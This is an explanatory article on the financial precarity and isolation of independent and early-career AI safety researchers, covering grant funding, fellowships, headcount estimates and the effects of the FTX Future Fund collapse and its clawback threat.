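# Isolation and precarity of independent and early-career AI safety researchers

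## Who these researchers are, and what isolation and precarity mean

AI safety is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially large-scale harm from very capable systems. Its best-known problem, alignment, is how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend.

Many people who do AI safety research, or are trying to start, have no permanent job. They live on a grant, a fellowship or their savings for some months, then have to find the next source of income. This insecurity is called precarity. Some of them are also isolated, with no supervisor and nobody nearby who understands their research.

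### Types of position

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a guide last updated in January 2025, divides work in the field into jobs in organisations, independent research, and academic research. These categories don't show most of the differences in security, so this section distinguishes five situations.

Independent researchers do AI safety research without an employer. Some live on grants, which charitable funds typically pay for a stated project and number of months. Others support themselves with savings or other work, or volunteer on someone else's project. They are limited by their runway, the number of months they can continue before their money runs out.

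A fellow has a place on a fixed-term research programme, usually lasting 9 weeks to 5 months, with a mentor and often a stipend. A stipend is a fixed payment for living costs, usually without an employee's benefits. Much of the data on early careers comes from MATS, a large fellowship based in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, that programme lasted ten weeks, and fellows could expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also met weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and obstacles.

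When the programme ends, fellows can apply for a 6 to 12 month extension with research funding and continued mentoring. About 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received one. Extension fellows may work from Berkeley, from London or remotely, and a remote fellow's working day can look much like that of an independent researcher on a grant.

Job-seekers are between positions or looking for their first. Many come from other professions. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026) is the account of a freelance web designer who has been trying to make the move since late 2025. Job-seekers often live on their own money, so the categories overlap.

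Permanent employees of AI companies, non-profits, government institutes and universities have contracts with no end date, so they are the natural comparison for researchers without permanent jobs. Even permanent jobs are not completely secure, however. A non-profit that depends on grants can keep its staff only while the grants last.

The term "early-career researcher" applies to people in most of these situations. It covers anyone in roughly their first years of AI safety work who has no long-term position in it, including both new graduates and, for example, a 45-year-old software engineer who changed fields last spring.

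### How independent research became a recognised route

John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) is an often-cited description of the independent route. Wentworth, a former data scientist, was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day to write, and he typically got a decision within about a month. He published most of his work on LessWrong, an internet forum where researchers discuss alignment.

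Wentworth used "independent" to mean "self-employment, and everything that goes with it". The researcher decides what to work on and why it matters, usually with no existing research agenda to follow. He distinguished this from being self-employed on paper but working under a mentor, which would describe many fellows today.

Wentworth argued for the route on the grounds that alignment research lacked what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, a shared set of problems, concepts and methods. If nobody yet knows the right way to frame a problem, it is useful to have people who are not committed to any established approach. Wentworth himself drew on systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. But a researcher who shares no framework with others has to put a lot of effort into explaining the work to them. In Wentworth's account, that explaining was also how researchers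 got paid. He reported a fund manager's rough rule that an applicant needed either an application that showed a real grasp of the problem, a reference from someone the fund trusted, or public writing that showed the same grasp. He expected most newcomers to depend on the writing.

The one-day application therefore followed a long stretch of unpaid preparation. Wentworth quit his job in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019, although he guessed that someone with his background who knew from the start where they were heading could do it in a few months. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is a first-person account of a less successful four-year attempt that overlapped with his. Its author had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, thanks to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but gave up after two funds turned down applications for more. One was the Long-Term Future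 Fund (LTFF), which Wentworth called the best funder for this kind of work. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but the guide for newcomers was written by Wentworth, who got further.

Wentworth's description is now history. The LTFF announced its closure in 2026, and fellowships have become the usual way in.

### Who pays individuals

Funders find it easier to pay an institution than a person. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, says in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grants to individuals were among those that were legally complex for its parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Even so, several kinds of funder make grants to individuals.

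Small-grant funds are the oldest source of funding. EA Funds reports that its Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, some of them to organisations. The fund's successor, the *Transformative AI Fund*, also accepts applications from individuals. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *Career development and transition funding* pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and career exploration, for people at any career stage and in any country. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has supported PhD students and postdoctoral researchers since 2021, but applications are paused for autumn 2026, according to its *Fellowships* page. Occasionally the money comes from a private person, or from many small donors through a crowdfunding site such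 as Manifund.

More recently, AI companies have started their own fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people through its four-month fellowship since early 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. A company that funds fellows may later hire them. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to join its staff, so for fellows who hope to do the same, the four months of research also serve as a job interview.

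### How many people there are

Nobody has published a count of the people in each of these situations. Existing estimates cover the whole field and are based mostly on lists of organisations.

In January 2023, Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* estimated the number at about 400 full-time equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. Two half-time researchers count as one full-time equivalent. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author checked team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output for a list of organisations, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each.

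That method could easily miss people. A reader of the post noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers might be one and a half to two times the estimate. The author replied that the earlier figures rose partly because the new list included more organisations, and partly because the new model used each organisation's present size for all past years. The second change inflates the past figures but not the current one, so the reader's correction is probably too large.

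The gap is more basic for independent researchers, because a list of organisations includes few of them. Only two of the technical entries are single named people, each counted as one full-time equivalent. MATS is listed with 20, which must be staff rather than fellows, since a single cohort of fellows is several times larger.

Fellowships give a very different number. Zurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people have written about hiring in the field, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, though without showing how the figure was reached. Set beside the 1,100, it seems to imply that fellows outnumber staff by about two to one. They don't. The 1,100 is a stock, the amount of labour at one moment, and the 2,000 to 2,500 is a flow, the number of people who pass through in a year. To turn a flow into a stock one multiplies it by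 the average length of stay:

average number present = number per year × length of stay in years

If every place were full-time and lasted ten weeks, 2,000 to 2,500 places a year would mean about 385 to 480 fellows at work on an average day. If each lasted five months, there would be about 830 to 1,040. The real figure depends on the mix of programmes, and part-time places lower it. The yearly total also counts people twice if they do two fellowships in one year. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, a remote programme that allows part-time work. Even so, temporary places are more than a marginal part of the field under almost any plausible assumptions.

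Any statement about what share of AI safety researchers live precariously is a guess, because no published census separates stable posts from temporary ones. Zurek says the field still lacks even a reliable headcount for 2026. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours runs a census of people who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but the post inviting them to sign up, *Fill out this census of everyone interested*, describes a recruitment list. Almost every question is optional, and 80,000 Hours passes the answers to organisations that are hiring and to people looking for a co-founder.

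### Precarity, isolation, loneliness and burnout

Precarity means depending on an income or position that is short-term, may not be renewed and is decided by others, whether or not it pays well. Isolation means lacking colleagues, supervision or informed feedback. An outsider could check for either by looking at a researcher's contract, bank balance and calendar.

Loneliness is different because it is a feeling of lacking company or understanding, so only the person concerned can report it. Burnout is also a state of the person. The World Health Organization defines it as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, with three components: exhaustion, growing distance from or cynicism about the job, and a reduced sense of effectiveness at work.

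Distinguishing the working conditions from the states of mind lets us investigate whether the conditions are distressing. If "isolated" meant "lonely", or "precarious" meant "worried about money", these conditions would be distressing by definition. Four imaginary cases show how much a researcher's working conditions and state of mind can differ.

A researcher can be in a precarious position without being poor or isolated. MATS (2026) offered fellows starting its autumn 2026 programme $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. This was enough to live on comfortably, but almost all of it was due to end after ten weeks. The high acceptance rate for extensions made the fellows' future less uncertain than it looked, though the decision was still someone else's. They were not isolated, because they had a mentor and a whole cohort around them.

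A lone researcher with two years' funding is isolated on every count but not yet precarious. The researcher has no colleague, supervisor or regular reader of drafts, but two years is a long time in a field where many positions last a few months. Twenty months later, the same person on the same grant has four months of funding left and is precarious. A survey with only the question "are you grant-funded?" would miss this change. It would be better to ask how many months of funding remain.

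A remote employee who never meets a colleague in person may have a permanent contract, a weekly call from a manager, and comments on each draft from people who know the subject. By these definitions, the employee is neither precarious nor isolated, but they may still be very lonely and go days without a conversation about anything except work.

The sociable grantee in a shared office with no mentor is the hardest to classify. This person eats lunch with a dozen others who care about AI safety, but none of them knows the project well enough to notice that the main experiment is flawed. They are colleagues in the everyday sense, but the grantee is still isolated in lacking supervision and informed feedback, while possibly being the least lonely of the four. Because a person can have one kind of support without the others, it is more useful to say which kind is missing than only to call them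 isolated. If the grant is short, the grantee is precarious as well.

Someone can fit any of the four descriptions without being burnt out, or even unhappy. Wentworth lived on a series of grants that other people decided on, which is close to a textbook case of precarity, but he told his readers it was "an awesome job".

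## Financial insecurity on short-term grants

Unlike a permanent employee, a grantee stops earning on an agreed date unless a funder approves more money. This affects when the researcher has to start applying again and how much of the current grant they can safely spend.

Much of the published data on what happens after someone asks a fund for six months of living costs comes from the LTFF, which has since closed, so the data describes past terms rather than current ones.

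### Applying and waiting

The application can be short. Coefficient Giving asks for a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, along with a CV, a half-page budget and answers to a few questions. The wait is harder because an applicant whose last grant has run out earns nothing while the fund decides, whereas someone who changes jobs can usually keep the old salary until the new one starts.

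*April 2023*, a payout report on the LTFF's previous sixteen months (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives a median response time of 29 days. The fund's mean over its whole history was 54 days. The two figures cover different periods, but a mean so far above the median suggests that a minority of applicants waited a very long time, and the fund's chair at the time admitted this. Applications had risen from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Most of the fund managers who read them had other jobs and worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund.

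One person who applied at the end of April 2023 had heard nothing four months later, despite sending two emails. An applicant to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund, expected a decision within a month. After three months the fund sent what looked like an approval, and a month later it explained that it wasn't one. The applicant had paused new projects in the meantime, and described financial losses and harm to their mental health. People with bad experiences are more likely to post about them, so these two cases don't show how common such waits were. Applicants who filled in EA Funds' anonymous feedback form at one point rated the processing time 4.58 out of 5 on average.

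Even two months is quick for philanthropy. One experienced fundraiser guessed that traditional funders take three to six months on average. But their applicants are usually charities, which may have other income and some reserves to get them through a delay that can leave an individual unable to pay rent.

Waiting times vary widely among the funds now open to individuals. Manifund can make a grant within days, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. But *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* points out that nobody there has to evaluate any particular project, so a proposal may never get an answer. Coefficient Giving aims to review applications within six weeks, and may go faster for people who ask. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* aims for eight weeks after each deadline. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that distributes several donors' money in rounds,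 set its first deadline for 23 August 2026 and promised recommendations on 23 October. The Transformative AI Fund hasn't announced a target yet, and EA Funds warned applicants to expect slower responses in its first months.

Funds sometimes stop processing requests. Readers discussing *EA Funds grantmaking pause runs 1 June–31 July* recall that when EA Funds merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism, it announced that it would not process requests submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August. Anyone who applied on 10 May therefore faced a wait of nearly twelve weeks. One reader had assumed that only payments would stop and that evaluation would continue, a misunderstanding that can upset an applicant's budget.

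### The decision

The LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, but only 19.3% over the next eleven months. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, count 159 acceptances among 825 applications in those eleven months. Excluding desk rejections (applications turned down without a full evaluation), the acceptance rate fell from 50.0% to 23.7%.

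The average grant was about $37,000 in the earlier period and $38,000 in the later one, counting grants to organisations and grants for work outside AI. So when the fund had less to spend, it seems to have made fewer grants rather than smaller ones, and the loss fell mainly on the people it refused.

Zhang and colleagues report that the fund also raised its bar for grants several times, to a peak around September 2023, then lowered it to roughly the early-2023 level by the following spring. A proposal rejected in September could therefore have passed six months later.

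The Long-Term Future Fund published a fictionalised list of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, to show donors its threshold for funding. One applicant asked for $60,000 to spend six months on independent research into deception by language models. This applicant had published at major machine-learning venues and expanded a technical volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150. Another applicant asked for $6,000 to do interpretability research at weekends, alongside a full-time job in industry. A doctoral student asked for $175,000 over three years. That is about $4,900 a month, roughly half the monthly rate of the six-month project, but for six times as long.

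The LTFF didn't reveal which of these it had accepted, and a reader complained that this made the list less useful. Because the details are invented, we can't use the list to work out typical sums. It does suggest that applicants close to the funding cutoff often had good records, in which case a refusal was weak evidence that someone lacked ability.

The Transformative AI Fund launched in August 2026 with about $1 million and hopes to raise much more. EA Funds says the fund's grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000. At the LTFF's old average grant size, $1 million would pay for about 26 grants, whereas the LTFF paid 141 in the eleven months to March 2024.

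Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, who each decide which projects to support. Its 22 regrantors have made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. The average grant is only about $15,000, and some projects have needed more than one. Manifund also makes everything public, so an applicant can't explain private circumstances in confidence. At LTFF, 38 recipients of grants in 2023–24 asked the fund to keep their names out of its public reports or to publish no report at all.

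### Payment without an employer

Grantees may not be paid as soon as their applications are accepted. The LTFF accepted 159 applications in the eleven months to March 2024 but paid out 141 grants. Some of the remaining grantees may have been paid later or found money elsewhere. A grantee who resigns from a job after being accepted may still have to wait for legal checks and a bank transfer, whereas a new employee normally has a contract with a start date.

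Grantees have to do much of what an employer would do. In countries where employers deduct income tax from wages, grantees have to set aside part of the stipend for the tax bill. Pension contributions also come out of the stipend, as does health insurance where the state doesn't provide it. Grantees usually get no sick pay, so a month of illness uses up a sixth of a six-month grant and leaves the researcher with less to show when applying for the next one.

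Living on short-term grants can also make it hard to rent a home or get a visa, even for a researcher who receives $8,000 a month. A landlord may want payslips or a letter from an employer, and a grant agreement with two months left on it is poor proof of income. Many work visas require an employer as sponsor, and a fund that pays someone a stipend is not their employer.

The LTFF acknowledged that it provided no health insurance, office space or operations support, and that its stipends often gave less financial security than a full-time job. Even so, its managers commonly offered new grantees about 70% of what they would earn in industry. They wanted to pay people fairly, but also to conserve the fund's money and deter applicants who mainly wanted an easy income.

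One of the managers thought that self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more than employees, to cover costs such as insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Without this allowance, a stipend at 70% of the industry salary was worth only 50 to 58% of that salary to the grantee. Stipends also varied widely. In spring 2023 the fund's six-month stipends for research and study ranged from $6,000, for someone who planned to start a group in Buenos Aires, to $50,000.

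### Reporting and renewal

Towards the end of the grant, the researcher has to show what they have done and ask for more. If a decision takes two months, a researcher on a six-month grant must apply after four months to avoid a gap in funding, with only those months' results to show. Waiting until the work is finished makes for a stronger application but risks two months without pay.

Employers usually have to give notice before ending a permanent contract, and the employee may qualify for severance pay or unemployment insurance. Grantees have none of these protections by default. If a funder refuses to renew a grant in its last week, the grantee gets no more than a week's notice.

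Funders' rules can make it harder for grantees to save for a gap in funding. Coefficient Giving asks people with career development grants to report any other income or funding they receive during the grant, and may then change the grant's amount or length. This lets the same budget support more people, but a grantee who takes paid weekend work to build up savings could lose some of the grant.

Short-term grants can be renewed for years. The LTFF supported Logan Smith, who worked on finding interpretable structure inside language models, with $40,000 every six months for two years. That is $80,000 a year, a comfortable income in most places, but Smith could never have assured a lender or landlord of more than six months of it at a time.

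### How gaps reduce income

The monthly stipend overstates what a grantee lives on if there are unpaid months between grants. Over a whole cycle:

average monthly income = total grant ÷ (paid months + unpaid months)

A hypothetical six-month grant of $30,000 pays a researcher $5,000 a month before tax. If the researcher then waits three months without pay while the fund decides on a renewal, the average over the nine months falls to $3,333 a month. With a one-month wait the average is $4,286, and with a six-month wait it is $2,500.

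So far this assumes that the renewal always succeeds. Suppose instead that each application succeeds with probability *p*, and that a researcher who fails applies again at once, with another unpaid wait of *w* months. On average it takes 1/*p* applications to win a grant, so the average unpaid time between grants is *w*/*p* months. For the same $30,000 grant, average income in the long run is then $30,000 ÷ (6 + *w*/*p*):

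| Unpaid wait per application | Every application succeeds | Half succeed | A quarter succeed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | $4,286 | $3,750 | $3,000 |
| 2 months | $3,750 | $3,000 | $2,143 |
| 3 months | $3,333 | $2,500 | $1,667 |
| 6 months | $2,500 | $1,667 | $1,000 |

Halving the chance of success reduces average income as much as doubling the wait. A slow fund that renews nearly all its grants can therefore be better for grantees than a fast one that rejects most renewals.

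The figures in the right-hand column are probably too pessimistic for renewals. A quarter is close to the LTFF's 2023–24 acceptance rate after desk rejections, but that rate covers all applicants, and a fund knows more about people it has already supported. Researchers can also apply to several funds at once, apply before their money runs out, or take other work. But the table's long-run averages hide how long some researchers go without funding. With a three-month wait and even odds, half of researchers get a new grant after three months, while one in eight are still without one after nine. Those who wait longest need savings, or someone to support them, to stay in the field.

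### Nine months of funding in a four-year attempt

*I'm leaving AI alignment* is a software developer's account of facing most of these problems. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, and decided that he needed $5,000 a month, which he said sounds like a lot to a student but not to anyone who knows the market rates for software developers. He had to use it to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without funding. He also lost working time to accounts and taxes.

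His attempt lasted from April 2016 to March 2020, and he had funding for less than a fifth of that time. In 2017 and 2018 he mostly supported himself with part-time work. Meanwhile he wrote software that he hoped would persuade one AI safety organisation to hire him, and applied unsuccessfully to another.

In early 2020, AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams do research projects, offered him a place and chose his proposal for one of its teams. But the LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund had turned him down, and he couldn't cover his living costs from March to May, when the camp ran. He decided to go back to software, which he enjoyed more.

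He didn't blame the funders. He said that everyone treated him well, and that he failed because he knew too little mathematics and machine learning, worked inefficiently and had too few relationships with researchers. He also had family reasons for staying in Kagoshima, far from where those researchers worked.

Two weeks after publishing the account, he added that his biggest strategic mistake was probably trying to produce results and get a job from the start. He thought he should have spent 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning, and that he would then have made faster progress in 2019, once someone was paying him. Short grants reward people who can show results quickly, but he made the mistake before he had any grant, so the pressure to produce something came at least partly from the competition for jobs.

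### The argument over short grants

Short grants are a cheap way for a funder to find out who is good at research. With $1.2 million, a fund could support ten people for two years at $5,000 a month, or forty people for six months. Funding forty lets it see the work of four times as many people and offer renewals to those who do well. EA Funds expects most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants to achieve little or nothing, and a few great successes to justify the rest. On that view, it makes sense to try as many people as possible.

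Some small grants have worked well. The LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computing power for what Zhang and colleagues describe as his first technical AI safety project, which led to a published paper and benchmark. Bryce Cai, a former start-up founder, got three to six months of support from Coefficient Giving to move into AI safety. During the grant he took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which then hired him full-time. Cai said the money "took a large weight off" his back, and estimated that his move would have taken several months longer without it. Funders chose both examples, so they show only that a short grant can be enough. It helped that neither man needed a second grant, since Clymer's paid for computing power rather than living expenses and Cai's led to a job.

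One objection to short grants is that they move the risk to the person least able to carry it. A fund with forty grantees can plan for most of them to disappoint, but each grantee has only one project and loses their income if it fails. At the Kagoshima developer's rate of $5,000 a month, for example, nine months would have cost his funder $45,000, a modest price for learning that the research wasn't going well enough to continue, while he lost four years.

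Employers sometimes pay temporary staff extra to make up for job insecurity. The LTFF's 70% rule lowered pay instead, although the fund still considered its stipends large by the standards of most non-profits.

Critics also doubt that six months is long enough for a fair test. One alignment researcher argued that a newcomer may need a year of study before starting a year-long project, and that after those two years they might be unable to return to their old career. The same researcher thought a first grant was fairly easy to get, but saw no plan for the years after it unless one of the big AI companies offered a job.

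A lack of money doesn't fully explain why small grants are so short. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, and Manifund made 234, worth about $6 million. Making the small grants twice as long would add little to the field's total spending.

Grant assessors are also in short supply. In explaining the LTFF's closure, EA Funds reports that unusual grants, including some to individuals, took a disproportionate amount of time. Short grants make that problem worse, because supporting someone for two years takes four assessments with six-month grants but only one with a two-year grant.

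In early 2023, one participant in an online discussion of independent research argued that alignment funding was still considerably easier to win than funding for most other non-commercial research, even though the previous two months had been especially hard. The participant said that many PhD programmes accept fewer than 10% of applicants, and that many expect students to find their own grants or spend long hours teaching. On acceptance rates alone, the participant was right. The LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications in that period, and even its later rate of 19.3% was about twice as high as 10%.

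A PhD place often comes with several years of funding, while a grant may last six months. Four years of unbroken support from six-month grants requires one successful application and then seven renewals. If the first application has a 19.3% chance and each renewal an 80% chance, the probability of winning all eight is about 4%. With a 90% chance at each renewal, it is about 9%. These renewal rates are only illustrative, and an independent researcher may not want four years of funding. For someone who does, grants were probably no easier to get than a PhD place, and a PhD student who finishes with mediocre results still has a degree.

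Short grants are much easier to justify the first time a fund supports someone than in later rounds. A fund that has never seen someone's research learns a lot from six months of it. By the time it considers a fourth grant to the same person, it has eighteen months of work to judge by. The fund learns little more by limiting that grant to six months, while the researcher still has to plan around an income that could stop within half a year.

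## The FTX Future Fund collapse and the funding cycles after it

A funding shock is a sudden fall in the money available to a whole field, for reasons unrelated to the quality of anyone's research. Unlike a refused renewal, which takes away one researcher's income and leaves other funds' budgets unchanged, a shock affects many people at once and can undo decisions that funders have already made.

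People who lose their funding at the same time also have to compete for what is left. Suppose two funds each receive 50 applications and can accept 20, a success rate of 40%. If one fund collapses and all 50 of its applicants turn to the other, that fund can still accept only 20, now out of 100. The success rate falls to 20% although nobody's work has got worse, and the 20 people the collapsed fund had accepted have to apply again alongside everyone else.

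AI safety's best-documented funding shock was the collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022.

### From launch to bankruptcy

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he would spend his wealth on good causes. Its philanthropic arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June 2022 it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, about four times what the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave away in nine years.

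AI safety was one of several causes the fund supported, and *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* puts the amount earmarked for it at $30 million. The average grant or investment was about half a million dollars, so much of the money must have gone to organisations. Individuals could get smaller sums through a regranting programme, in which FTX authorised agents to make grants on their own initiative with limited oversight. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, Elizabeth describes receiving $33,000 this way for a project to find and train research analysts. She says the programme also funded many independent AI safety researchers, but doesn't give a number.

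The FTX Future Fund had stopped paying grants by Wednesday 9 November 2022. Its staff resigned the next day, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on Friday 11 November. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

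Some people had already made plans that depended on grants they never received. Howcroft interviewed Korbinian Kettnaker, who had started a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. He was relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant, which he expected to arrive before his first end-of-term bill. After the collapse, his college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left on 1 February.

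The collapse also ended a software developer's plans for the next year. Markus writes in *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* that he spent the first half of 2022 giving free technical support to about 45 organisations and individuals. The Future Fund grant was meant to pay for two more staff and give him a salary and an employment contract, which he needed for residency in Belgium. He hadn't received any of the money because he had chosen a type of Belgian foundation that needs a royal decree, and he was still waiting for approval. Luckily, the delay meant he had no FTX money to give back.

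Neither man was an AI safety researcher, but an independent researcher with a promised grant was in the same position, having turned down or given up other options for money that suddenly was not coming.

### Emergency money

The remaining funders tried to help but also had to protect their own budgets. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced that it would probably become more selective in its grants for long-term causes, including AI safety, though it didn't yet know by how much. The collapse had removed a large funder while the number of people seeking money was still growing.

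Open Philanthropy also invited people who had lost Future Fund money to apply if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community around these causes. The form was short, and applicants could attach their old Future Fund proposals instead of writing new ones. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases. But although these applicants had already won grants, it judged their applications by its usual standard, which it was about to raise, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them.

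Some grantees hoped Open Philanthropy would promise to cover them if FTX's creditors demanded the money back. Open Philanthropy didn't expect to offer this guarantee, which could have made lawsuits more likely, because creditors have little to gain from suing a student who has no money unless a wealthy backer would pay.

Nonlinear, a small non-profit, offered bridge grants of less than $10,000 through a form that took under ten minutes to complete. One of its interns later counted about 40 applications and said Nonlinear had approved about ten of the most urgent. Around eight applicants needed an answer within a week, and one needed it in less than three days. Emergency funding attracts the people in most trouble, so these figures don't represent grantees in general, but they do show that some were close to running out of money. A bridge grant would have lasted less than two months for a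 researcher spending $5,000 a month.

### How clawbacks work

People who had already received their grants might have to return them. When a company goes bankrupt, the lawyers and managers who run its estate can try to recover some of its earlier payments to repay creditors. This is called a clawback, and US law gives them two main ways to do it.

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, in this case from 13 August 2022. It is meant to stop a failing company from paying a few favoured creditors while the others get nothing. The estate doesn't have to prove dishonesty, but it must show that the payment settled an existing debt. It is debatable whether a charitable grant does that, and lawyers disagreed at the time about how likely such claims were to succeed against grantees.

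A bankruptcy estate can bring a fraudulent-transfer claim over payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing under federal law, and sometimes earlier under state law. The recipient may be innocent. The estate can win by showing either that the payer intended to cheat its creditors, or that the payer was insolvent and didn't get reasonably equivalent value in return. Grants are vulnerable on the second ground because a research paper doesn't return any money to the company that paid for it.

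Suppose FTX awarded three researchers $30,000 each. The first received the money in June 2022, about two months too early for a preference claim but well within the period for a fraudulent-transfer claim. If $10,000 was still in the bank in November, the researcher had to choose between living on it for two months, at $5,000 a month, and setting it aside in case of a lawsuit.

A researcher who was paid in September and had already spent the money was exposed to both kinds of claim. Spending the money was not in itself a defence, so the estate could still demand it, and the researcher would have had to repay it from savings or later earnings. Their best protection was probably the cost of a lawsuit, which could easily use up much of what the estate stood to recover.

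The researcher who had been promised a grant but not paid had nothing to return. If the agreement was binding, they could claim the $30,000 from the estate as a creditor, though nobody knew in November 2022 whether any money would be left for them. In the meantime they had none of the grant money and needed another income immediately, whereas the other two could carry on until somebody asked for the money back.

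Real cases were harder to classify because FTX's philanthropy paid people through several legal entities. One of them, the FTX Foundation, wasn't among the companies in the original bankruptcy filing. The law sometimes lets a bankruptcy estate pursue people who received the money second-hand, but they have better defences than direct recipients. A grantee might therefore have had to trace a payment through several organisations to work out which rules applied, and would have needed a bankruptcy lawyer to be sure.

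### How the claims ended

On 5 February 2023, FTX asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month and said it might sue those who didn't. The statement didn't name the Future Fund. Howcroft spoke to an American student who was trying to return a grant of more than $150,000 but couldn't comment on the process. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, had heard from about a dozen recipients with between $100,000 and $2 million each. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and he said many would "sit tight" for the time being.

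The largest known repayments came from organisations. The Alignment Research Center's *Funding from FTX* (2022) announced that the centre, a non-profit, would set aside $1.25 million to return to FTX's customers or creditors. The centre had spent little of the money and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. BERI, another non-profit, returned all its FTX funds in a settlement. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that its two charities, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, paid FTX's estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022.

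Offering a partial repayment didn't always work. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had received about $4 million and spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse. It offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets and cash, but the estate refused and made no counter-offer.

Individuals with small grants had more reason for hope. In *Habryka's Quick takes*, a forum thread by Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, a commenter pointed to court papers on the Effective Ventures settlement. According to the papers, it would have been uneconomical to sue the many smaller recipients to whom the charity had passed on FTX money. Early in 2024, FTX's lawyers also told the court that they expected to repay customers and other creditors in full, at November 2022 values. That weakened the practical case for pursuing people who had done nothing wrong.

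The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension. Grantees the estate hadn't sued by then should be safe, unless they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. People outside the United States may be less certain. A grantee in New Zealand expected to wait until a six-year limit under local law had passed, though he thought his grant was too small for anyone to pursue.

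The threat of clawbacks seems never to have materialised for most individual grantees, but it lasted two years, four times as long as a typical six-month grant.

### What is known about the psychological effects

Nobody has published a comparison of grantees' mental health before and after the collapse. The closest thing is Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, a survey of the effective altruism movement, which promotes giving and careers that do as much good as possible and had close ties to FTX's philanthropy. The results cover 1,312 people who answered in December 2022. Thirteen percent agreed that the crisis had substantially harmed their mental health in the short term, and 4% expected substantial long-term harm.

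Short-term harm was more common among people who were highly involved in the movement and those who prioritized long-term causes such as AI risk. Grantees probably belonged to both groups more often than other respondents, so losing money may explain part of the pattern. But people with secure jobs could also be distressed to learn that their movement's most famous donor was a fraudster, and the published results don't separate these two causes. The survey also closed on 1 January 2023, five weeks before FTX asked for its money back, so it couldn't measure the effects of waiting for a possible lawsuit.

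First-hand accounts better convey how the collapse felt, but the most detailed are by people on the edges of AI safety. Kettnaker described "a surreal moment" when distant news suddenly became part of his own life. Markus was again very uncertain about his income, but relieved that he hadn't built an organisation on potentially criminal money.

Elizabeth's account is mostly about guilt. She received her money in the summer of 2022, outside the 90-day window, and had about a fifth of it left. She waited for the estate to contact her but got only one email, which she ignored because it looked like a scam. After the legal deadline passed, her friends were confident she could keep the money, but she felt "gross" when she imagined justifying this to a stranger. She emailed the estate for months and got no reply, then decided to give the money to a food charity.

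One freelancer was able to stop her FTX-funded project overnight because she had other clients and healthy savings. She knew another grantee who had quit her job and moved to another country because of FTX money, then had to pay to move home and start again. The collapse was an upheaval for that grantee but an awkward moral problem for the freelancer, largely because the freelancer had more to fall back on.

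*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that people connected with the AI groups FTX had funded were afraid of clawbacks. This is the nearest thing to direct testimony from AI safety, but they spoke anonymously, and the article doesn't describe how badly the fear affected them. It is reasonable to infer from their circumstances that independent AI safety researchers with FTX grants had the same worries as everyone else, and that those whose money would run out soonest suffered most.

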